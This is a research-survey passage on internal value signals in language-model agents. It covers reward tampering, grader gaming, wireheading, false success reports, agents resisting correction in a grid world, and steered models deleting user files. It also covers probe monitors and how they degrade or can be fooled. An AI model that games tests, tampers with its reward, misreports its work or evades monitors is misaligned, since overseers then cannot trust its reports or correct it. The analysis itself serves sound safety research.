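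The estimates were less reliable at the start, when the buffer held little data. For the smaller DeepSeek model, predictions initially fell while rewards were rising. In later experiments, Choi and colleagues used the other response's reward as the baseline for the first 16 steps, until the probe had enough examples. In the runs with six kinds of task, the average reward stayed slightly below the baseline, so the probe tended to overestimate success.

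Such errors matter little for a baseline. If the probe overestimates a prompt's value by 0.1, it lowers the credit of every possible response to that prompt by 0.1, and the average update doesn't change. A poor estimate makes training noisier and slower but doesn't bias the policy toward the wrong responses.

### When an estimate replaces the reward

This protection disappears if the estimate replaces the reward. Suppose a probe overrates confidently worded answers by 0.3. A confident guess with a 50% chance of being right would then score 0.8, while a cautious answer with a 70% chance would score 0.7. Training on these scores would make confident guesses more common. The risk is realistic for a probe that relies partly on entropy, since a model can become more certain about its wording without becoming more accurate.

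*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) identifies a pattern in how hidden states change during successful reasoning, and suggests it could serve as a reward for training without labelled answers. The pattern is weaker in tasks that mainly require knowledge, so a policy trained to produce it might learn to reason at length about questions it could answer better by recalling a fact.

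Choosing among sampled answers optimizes a score less strongly than training does. When Li and Zhu increased the number of candidates from 8 to 64, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 percentage points but did not fall in any of the eight settings they tested. By contrast, Rafailov and colleagues found that searching more widely with their learned score made summaries worse. Selection is limited to answers the policy already produces, whereas training can make rare answers common, including ones unlike anything the probe was trained on.

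An ordinary policy-gradient update treats the probe's score as a fixed number, so it makes high-scoring text more likely but does not directly push the activations for a given text towards a higher score. An algorithm that also backpropagated through the probe would push them directly, and could therefore raise the score without changing the text.

Step-by-step credit carries some of the same risk. In the last column of the bug-fixing table, the estimate after an action helps determine that action's credit. If the estimate rose whenever the agent ran the tests, the agent would learn to run them over and over, although a rise of the same size after every action would favour none of them. The progress advantage from Oh and colleagues also scores individual steps, and using it as a reward would carry a similar risk.

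The middle column avoids this problem because the estimate is made before the action and the credit still depends on the actual outcome. It also doesn't need a second response, since an estimate made before an action can't depend on which action the policy then samples. Choi and colleagues leave credit for individual tokens to future work. A probe used this way could reduce noise at each step without biasing the average update, but in a successful run like the bug fix, it would still reward the harmful rewrite.

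Refitting the probe to new outcomes, as POISE does, would correct some of the errors that a policy learns to exploit. But this requires a steady supply of actual rewards. Where those are available, training can use them directly and keep the probe as a baseline.

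## What the signal means for reward tampering

A coding agent's reward usually comes from a process that people built, such as a script that runs tests and reports the results. A capable agent may be able to interfere with that process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage it to do the task its designers had in mind. The paper defines reward tampering as the agent inappropriately influencing the reward process itself. If an agent acts on a value function, its willingness to tamper may depend on whether that function predicts the observed reward or the intended one.

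### Ways to get reward without doing the task

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two kinds. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that computes the reward, or the human feedback that trains this rule. In input tampering, it changes the information the rule receives about the world. They don't count gaming as tampering, because in gaming the agent exploits a flaw in the rule without changing it. "Reward hacking" is a broader term for any unintended way of obtaining reward.

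| What a coding agent does | Kind of behaviour | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the test script so that every test passes | Reward function tampering | The rule that computes the reward |
| Forges the log that the test script reads | Input tampering | The information the rule receives |
| Hard-codes the answers that the tests check | Gaming | Only the submitted program |
| Raises its own internal estimate of success | Altering an estimate | Only the agent's activations |

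Altering an estimate differs from the other behaviours because it doesn't normally change the reward. Everitt and colleagues classify a 1954 rat experiment as tampering. The rats pressed a button to stimulate their brain's pleasure centre, and even forgot to eat and sleep. In a rat, the signal and the reward are hard to separate, but for most language models a separate program computes the reward, so a higher internal signal doesn't increase the reward. A model could still change its own activations through the text it writes. For example, a progress signal might rise at later tokens if the model wrote that a task was nearly finished.

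### From prediction to tampering

The worrying argument has four steps:

1. The internal signal predicts observed reward.
2. The agent chooses the actions that the signal favours.
3. Tampering raises observed reward, and the signal reflects this in advance.
4. The agent therefore tends to tamper when it can.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the conclusion with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings on the grid determine whether each rock and each diamond earns +1 or −1, and the agent can change a setting by walking over it. The designers want diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks, and a user corrects them if the agent visits. The agent gets the most observed reward by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything.

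That agent maximises observed reward by assumption. For language models, the evidence on the first step is ambiguous because observed and intended reward are usually the same in the data. In the guessing game that Jiang and colleagues used to build the value axis, the player received +1 exactly when it satisfied the criterion, so a direction built from such games could track either the feedback or real success. The Nemotron model's higher readings on prompts that suggested an evaluation are just as ambiguous.

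The second step is also uncertain because agents often fail to choose the action that a probe of their activations ranks highest. The third step requires the signal to work in situations the agent may never have met in training. Ordinary coding runs contain no examples of what happens after an agent rewrites its grader, so an estimate learned from them has no direct evidence about that case. A language model might still predict the result, because it can read the test script and has learned from human writing what such an edit would do.

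### What reward does in training

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the assumption that training on reward produces an agent that seeks reward. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. If a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a can, training strengthens the computations that lead it to recognise trash and pick it up. If the agent later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because pressing it was not one of the actions that training reinforced.

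Turner argues that training for high reward need not eventually produce agents that pursue reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as such. An agent that wants clean floors would even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it could turn the agent into one that no longer cleans.

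Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Value iteration, by contrast, repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state. If a distant state has a huge reward, these updates carry its value back from state to state until the policy heads there from anywhere. Turner replies that real agents can't explore every state, and so never discover many of the rewards that tampering could bring.

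This reply is weaker for language models, which can learn about tampering from text. Turner acknowledges not having analysed how pretraining changes the argument. A pretrained model already has information about rewards and graders, so it may reason about the grader early in reinforcement learning. If that reasoning helps the model earn reward, training can strengthen the reasoning. Turner also accepts that an agent that presses the button by chance will become more likely to press it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict the effects of pressing it.

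The argument therefore shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce an estimate of observed reward that guides choices, though a particular model might still have one. A model that chose actions using such an estimate would be more like the value-iteration agent than the trash-collecting agent.

### Judging a plan by present values

The second step of the tampering argument can mean two things. The agent might choose the plan whose predicted outcome scores highest on its present estimate, or the plan that will leave its estimate highest. Only the second gives it a reason to alter the estimate. For example, if the present estimate is about whether a bug gets fixed, a future in which the estimate reads 1 but the bug is still there will score low on that present estimate.

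Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar design for reward functions, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent simulates the consequences of its plans and scores them with its current reward function, even if a plan would change that function. It therefore gains nothing by changing the function to give higher rewards in the future.

How much this protects against tampering depends on what is being estimated. Suppose an agent can't fix a bug and considers two other plans. The ratings below are invented, and success is worth 1.

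| What the agent uses to rate a plan | Replace the test script with one that always passes | Make the internal estimate read 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | 1 | 0 |
| Whether its program would pass the present tests | 0 | 0 |
| What its estimate will read afterwards | Depends on what the estimate tracks | 1 |

An agent that predicts the reward it will receive has a reason to replace the script that computes that reward, but no reason to alter its own estimate. An agent that judges outcomes by the current tests has no reason to do either. It could still game those tests, though, because it would approve of a program that passes them with hard-coded answers.

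It can also make an agent resist correction. In the grid, an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks if it scores plans by its present settings but expects its later actions to follow the new ones. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its settings would never change. This agent neither avoids the user nor edits the settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. Their analysis assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

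### An agent that finds a flaw in its grader

Testing a coding agent with a flawed grader could show whether an internal signal predicts observed reward or success at the intended task. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of fixing a bug, and then notices that the grader accepts any program that prints "OK". A signal that predicts observed reward should rise at that moment if the agent is likely to use the flaw, but a signal that predicts success at the intended task should not.

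The size of the rise depends on the policy. Let p be the chance of success if the agent works honestly, e the probability that it exploits the flaw instead, and x the chance that the exploit earns the reward. If exploiting the flaw leaves the bug in place, the two values are

V_observed = e·x + (1 − e)·p

V_intended = (1 − e)·p

With p = 0.3, e = 0.8 and x = 0.95, the observed value rises from 0.3 to 0.82 and the intended value falls to 0.06. If the agent would never exploit the flaw, both stay at 0.3. A steady signal could therefore mean that the agent values the intended task or only that it doesn't expect to cheat. Action values avoid this ambiguity because printing "OK" has an observed value of 0.95 and an intended value of 0, regardless of how likely the agent is to do it.

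An honest agent can also be tested with the opposite flaw, a grader that rejects even correct programs. The observed value should then collapse while the intended value stays the same.

| What the agent discovers | Value of observed reward | Value of the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts any program that prints "OK" | Rises if the agent may exploit this | Stays the same or falls |
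| The grader rejects correct programs | Falls | Stays the same |
| A library already contains the function it needs | Rises | Rises |
| Another project's grader has a flaw | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The last two discoveries are controls. Discovering the library tests whether the signal responds to real progress, and discovering the other project's grader tests whether it merely responds to text about flawed tests. Researchers should also fit the probe or direction on ordinary tasks before they introduce any flaw. If they trained it on examples of flawed graders, the labels on those examples would determine which reward it learned to predict.

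No published experiment appears to have made this comparison, although researchers have recorded activations while a model cheats.

### Desperation and cheating

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, including "desperate" and "calm", they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text.

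They then gave the model coding tasks that it could not complete legitimately. Anthropic's summary of the study (2026) describes one run in which the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, which allowed a shortcut that would not work for lists in general. The reading on the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

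The final drop is consistent with a signal that tracks observed reward, since the model had passed the tests without solving the general problem. But this is one example, and "desperate" does not measure expected success. A hopeless task with nothing at stake has a low value but gives no reason for desperation. The vectors also reflect the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, so the reading may have dropped only because the next passage was about success. A useful experiment would compare a shortcut with a genuine solution when both produce the same message from the tests.

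Steering the model with the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often on a set of tasks, and steering with the "calm" vector made it cheat less. In some runs with the "desperate" vector, the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical while it cheated.

A simple explanation for this result is that desperate people in human writing often cut corners, and the vector makes similar behaviour more likely. The result doesn't show that the model cheats to feel less desperate or to lower the reading, because the researchers kept adding the vector whatever the model did, so cheating could not remove it. Here the signal affected the action, whereas tampering with the signal would require the model to choose an action because of its effect on the signal.

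Another experiment bears more directly on the second step of the tampering argument. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and calculated an Elo score, a rating used in chess, for each activity. Adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens describing an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The model tends to choose options that it represents more positively. This fits an agent that judges options by its present values, but it isn't evidence that the agent tries to change those values.

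### A button that offers relief

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, tested directly whether models act to end an internal state. They built a "pain" direction for each of 25 open-weight models by contrasting sentences about painful situations with controls such as fear and anger. They fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to stop automatically denying that they feel pain, then steered each along its pain direction and asked it to choose between two buttons.

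The model was told that one button would bring relief. Pressing it removed the pain vector in one condition and did nothing in another. Other conditions paired a random vector with a working button, or used no steering. If the model acts to end the state, it should press the relief button more often under the pain vector and stop once the vector is gone.

The larger models seemed to do the latter. When the relief button also caused harm, such as deleting the user's files, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models pressed it again in 24% to 72% of trials if the first press had removed the vector, and in 88% to 97% if it had not. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, the difference was almost as large with the random vector (52 percentage points) as with the pain vector (58). Steering seems to weaken the model's usual avoidance of harmful options, and ending it seems to restore that avoidance.

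The first choices are even harder to explain as a search for relief. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose each button over a switch connected to nothing.

| Button | No steering | Random vector | Pain vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieves the model's pain, with no downside | 86% | 81% | 56% |
| Deletes the user's poems and family photos, with no promise of relief | 0% | 13% | 75% |

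The pain vector made the model less likely to take free relief and much more likely to do harm for no benefit. The model pressed the button that deleted the photos less often when it also promised relief, in 55% of trials. These choices may not reflect a preference for harm, because in a related test the steered model named the harmful button on 52% of prompts both when the researchers asked which button was better to press and when they asked which was worse.

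A model may also fail to seek relief because it doesn't recognise the state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 steered trials, although a probe could distinguish pain from sadness in the activations almost perfectly. The same model still deleted the user's photos in at least 80% of trials when the alternative was to turn on a lamp. An internal state can therefore affect a model's choices even when the model can't report it.

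Tagliabue and colleagues tried other designs, including buttons with no descriptions, and found no sign of relief-seeking at the same steering strength. In earlier work by Black and Bloom, models gave themselves steering vectors when users were frustrating. Tagliabue and colleagues note that such designs often lack the controls needed to distinguish relief-seeking from a liking for the tool.

The results are good evidence against relief-seeking in these models, but weaker evidence about value estimates, because pain is different from expected success. A vector strong enough to disrupt how a model avoids harm may also disrupt how it seeks relief. A closer test would offer an agent two unlabelled tools that don't affect its task. One would raise its value-axis reading, and the other would add a random vector of the same size. If the agent consistently preferred the first tool, in settings where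 the vector itself doesn't bias the choice, that would be evidence that it acts to change its estimate.

### Models that set their own reward

Models can also learn to inflate a reward without any internal value function. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B graded their own work on three tasks. When the grades determined the reward, the models learned to ignore the task and give themselves perfect tens. Separating the grade from the reward mostly solved the problem.

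Ordinary policy-gradient training is enough to explain this. The grade is part of the model's output, so training makes high grades more likely, as it does any other rewarded text. The model doesn't have to predict reward or want it. This fits Turner's account of what reward does and the warning about leaving the button within reach.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removed the direct incentive to give high grades. Qwen3.5-2B answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and after each answer it chose a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. GRPO applied that reward to the answer. The rating earned reward only for being a valid number, so training favoured answers that the model would rate highly but did not directly reward generous ratings.

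Sixty training runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with one of two rating requests, but ended very differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, others wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one said its own answer deserved full marks. This may be partly because the untrained model already gave itself high ratings. If most ratings in a GRPO group are 9, a few chance differences can determine what training reinforces.

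Zhong describes this as a toy project, and it didn't measure whether the ratings matched any internal estimate. The model chose a written number, not an activation. If developers instead used a probe's output as the reward, the model's activations would be part of the reward process. Writing text that raised the probe's reading without improving the work would then be a form of input tampering.

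## Using the signal to monitor agents

An overseer, either a person or another program, can read a progress signal without training the model on it. The aim is to learn something about a run that the agent's own messages leave out.

Agents often report success after failing. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announce when they have finished. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, these agents claimed success in 75.8% of their failed runs. In *RUIBench* (2026), which has coding agents operate robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%.

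Some false claims can be detected without access to activations. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final images the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. An internal signal is more useful when the transcript and images look fine.

Suppose an agent reports success on 1,000 runs, of which 200 failed. A probe flags runs when its estimate of success is low. It flags half of the failed runs (100) and a tenth of the successful ones (80), which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.82 allows. By reviewing only these 180 runs, the overseer finds half of the false reports. The failure rate among the unflagged runs is about 12%, compared with 20% across all runs.

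In a flagged run, the signal might stay near 0.6 until the agent rewrites a shared function, then drop to 0.15 and stay there through the final message, where the agent claims that everything works. The overseer can use the drop to choose which step to inspect first. The drop doesn't prove that the step was a mistake, because value also falls when an agent discovers an existing problem.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the signal is high but an outside check rejects the work. The agent may be overconfident, the check may be faulty, or the signal may track something other than the intended task. The overseer can't tell which from the reading alone, but the mismatch is a reason to check the work another way.

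In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested whether hidden states add to what an agent's outputs reveal. They used three coding models on three kinds of task, and a method based on hidden states had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations. For the largest model on database queries, it scored 0.842, compared with 0.743 for the best output-based method. Each model attempted each task only once, so differences in task difficulty may explain much of these results.

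### Stopping runs early

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used hidden-state probes to decide when to abandon a run. They tested three small models in WebShop and TextCraft, a game about making items from recipes. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe estimated the chance of failure, and the system stopped the run if the estimate exceeded that round's threshold.

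The main danger is stopping runs that would have succeeded, and this risk can grow with each check. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they reject the same runs, but only 96% if they reject different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore searched for the combination of thresholds that saved the most tokens while keeping a chosen share of all successes.

With a target of keeping 90% of successes, the system saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of generated tokens, depending on the model and environment. A single check saved between 2.8% and 40.1%. The probes also outperformed a monitor that used five simple behavioural features, such as message length and the number of errors. For one model in WebShop, with a 95% target, monitoring saved 41.6% of tokens with hidden states and 9.9% without them.

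These figures come from replays of recorded runs, and the probes' scores pool different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that early predictions of this kind may largely reflect task difficulty. A monitor that detects difficulty can still save tokens, but an overall target for the share of successes kept may hide losses on hard tasks. If 90% of successes come from easy tasks, the monitor can meet a 90% target by stopping every attempt at the hard ones.

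Stopping may also add little when a policy already chooses better tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added a real behavioural monitor to such a policy, the average number of tasks solved fell slightly at every budget, by 0.6 to 4.2, though none of the differences was statistically clear. This fits their simulations, in which only much more accurate monitors helped.

Showing that a monitor will rarely stop successful runs takes a lot of data. Even if it stops none of n successful test runs, we can only be 95% confident that it will let at least a fraction 0.05^(1/n) of successful runs continue. With 114 successful test runs, that fraction is about 97.4%. Raising it to 99% takes 299 successful test runs.

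### Runs rescued and runs spoiled

Correcting an agent during a run can cause or prevent a success, whereas stopping the run can only prevent one. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict failure during a run. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. Whenever the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

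These interventions sharply lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it fell from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, it fell from 46.7% to between 12.2% and 16.7%.

Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of would-be successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

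p·r − (1 − p)·d

Intervention helps only if the failure rate p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at 12% and d at 56% for Qwen-3-8B, so the break-even failure rate was about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervention helped. The table compares this case with a hypothetical agent that has the same r and d but fails only 40% of the time.

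| Per 100 runs | Agent fails 89% of the time | Agent fails 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures rescued | 11 | 5 |
| Successes spoiled | 6 | 34 |
| Change in successes | +5 | −29 |

In the full ALFWorld test, the best gain in the main results was smaller, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

AUROC does not measure how an agent responds to correction. Vasudev and colleagues traced nearly all the harm to interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded immediately. After an intervention undid a single action, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and began searching needlessly, which triggered more interventions. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without the critic and 51% with it. With equally frequent interventions at random steps, it succeeded 49% of the time.

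Better prediction would prevent interventions from spoiling runs that would have succeeded, but it could not rescue many more failures. If the system had intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 percentage points. Always choosing the better of two finished runs would have raised it by 7 to 11 points.

A state value predicts how a run will turn out if the agent continues undisturbed. To decide whether to intervene, the overseer also needs the value after the intervention. The difference between the two is the advantage of the intervention, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) includes in its formal framework. If a warning would lower a run's value from 0.3 to 0.2, the run is best left alone. The agent's activations before the warning may not reveal that the value would drop, so Vasudev and colleagues recommend trying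 the intervention on 50 to 100 tasks first.

### Calibration over a run

An overseer who uses forecasts to decide whether a run is worth reviewing needs the actual probability of success, not just a ranking of runs. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the runs given a 0.7 chance of success do succeed.

Calibration at single steps doesn't guarantee calibration over a whole run, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out. Suppose an agent is correctly 95% confident in each of ten steps, and any failed step ruins the run. Then 95% of runs succeed if the failures all fall in the same runs, about 60% if the failures are independent, and only 50% if no run has more than one.

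A calibrated forecast can also be useless, because always giving the average success rate achieves good calibration. For one model that Mammen and colleagues tested on shell commands, a forecast based on token probabilities had an average calibration error of only 0.006, but its AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing.

The scoring rule from Raghu and colleagues penalises both faults. Its target at each step is the state value, here the chance of eventual success. If Fₜ is the forecast at step t and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the logarithmic version is

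Σ wₜ [Y log Fₜ + (1 − Y) log(1 − Fₜ)]

The weights wₜ are positive, add up to 1 and, by default, are larger for early steps. Scores closer to zero are better. A forecaster that always predicts 0.9 scores −0.11 on a successful run and −2.30 on a failed one. If half the runs succeed, it averages −1.20, while one that always predicts 0.5 averages −0.69. The exact value averages better than both if events during the run reveal anything about the outcome.

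Raghu and colleagues scored the confidence that Gemma 4 31B stated at each step of a customer-service benchmark, which was nearly always 0.90 or higher. Recalibrating these values improved the average score by 5.67 but changed AUROC by only 0.010. The recalibrated values were still barely better than always predicting the average success rate. Probes may do better, since *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found an internal probe substantially better calibrated than the probability its model stated.

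The consistency test also matters for an overseer who checks a signal repeatedly. Suppose the overseer stops a run as soon as the signal falls to 0.1. If the signal is the exact value, at most 10% of the stopped runs would have succeeded, however often the overseer checks. With a noisy probe, each check adds another chance of a falsely low reading. If that chance is 2% at each step, independently of other steps, the overseer will wrongly stop 64% of good runs within 50 steps.

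Stopping runs also removes the evidence needed to check the forecasts, because nobody learns how the stopped runs would have ended. The extension of the scoring rule to unfinished runs covers runs cut off by fixed limits on steps or computation, but not runs that a monitor stops. An overseer could still check the forecasts by letting a random sample of flagged runs continue.

### New tasks, models and updates

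A probe trained on one task often works on another, but less well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to distinguish reasoning that would recover the right answer from reasoning that would fail. When tested on other tasks, the probes beat chance in 587 of 600 task pairs for both models, but the average AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.62 to 0.65 between tasks of different types.

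Probes can also transfer well from one task to another but poorly in the reverse direction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a self-verification probe trained on a sentence-classification task had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia questions, but one trained on trivia scored only 0.587 on the classification task.

Monitors that use visible behaviour can be easier to transfer between models than monitors that read activations, since they don't depend on how a particular model arranges its activations. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), moving a behavioural failure predictor to another model lowered its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.15. Calibration may fail for only some agents. Cao's *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) tested a behavioural predictor on coding agents absent from its training data. The predictor persistently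 overstated the chance of success for GPT-5 mini by about 0.14 and the chance of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 0.11, but the study found no sign of equally large errors across agents in general.

Updates to a model can make a hidden-state probe out of date. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for properties such as harmful requests and private information, then changed the models. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning reduced it that much in 43% to 54% of cases. New probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present, but in a different direction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes on a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 steps.

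AUROC may barely change when a model update makes a probe's threshold unreliable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful prompts would wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. After one update, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main comparisons. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged but pushes more prompts over a fixed threshold.

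Both studies describe repairs that need no new labels. Duan restored the probes by learning a map from the new model's activations to the old model's, while Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts. These repairs rely on the old labels staying correct, as they do for harmless prompts, which are still harmless after an update. But value changes with the policy, so a probe applied to the mapped activations may still estimate the old chance of success, and a value monitor therefore needs outcomes from new runs.

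### Correlates and estimates the agent relies on

After an agent's behaviour changes, how much an overseer can trust the signal depends partly on whether the agent uses it. Suppose a probe predicts failure mainly from traces of error messages. If a new version of the agent sends errors to a file that it never opens, the probe will predict failure less often even though the agent's code is no better.

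An estimate that the agent relies on should be harder to separate from the agent's behaviour. If the agent uses the estimate to decide when to change its approach, a falsely high value will make it persist with failing approaches. That lowers its success rate, so training for success should favour accurate estimates. Training a model against a monitor can still make the monitor less informative. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

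If an agent relies on the signal, the signal better predicts what the agent will do, but not necessarily how good its work will be. An overconfident agent may have a high internal estimate and report success in line with it, so the monitor gives no warning. If the estimate predicts observed reward, it may also be high while the agent cheats.

The early-stopping probes in Ruan et al. and the success probes in Mammen et al. only read activations. Neither group altered the signal to see whether the agent's decisions changed. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that these signals are correlates, and overseers should check them against new outcomes whenever the model, the tools or the tasks change.
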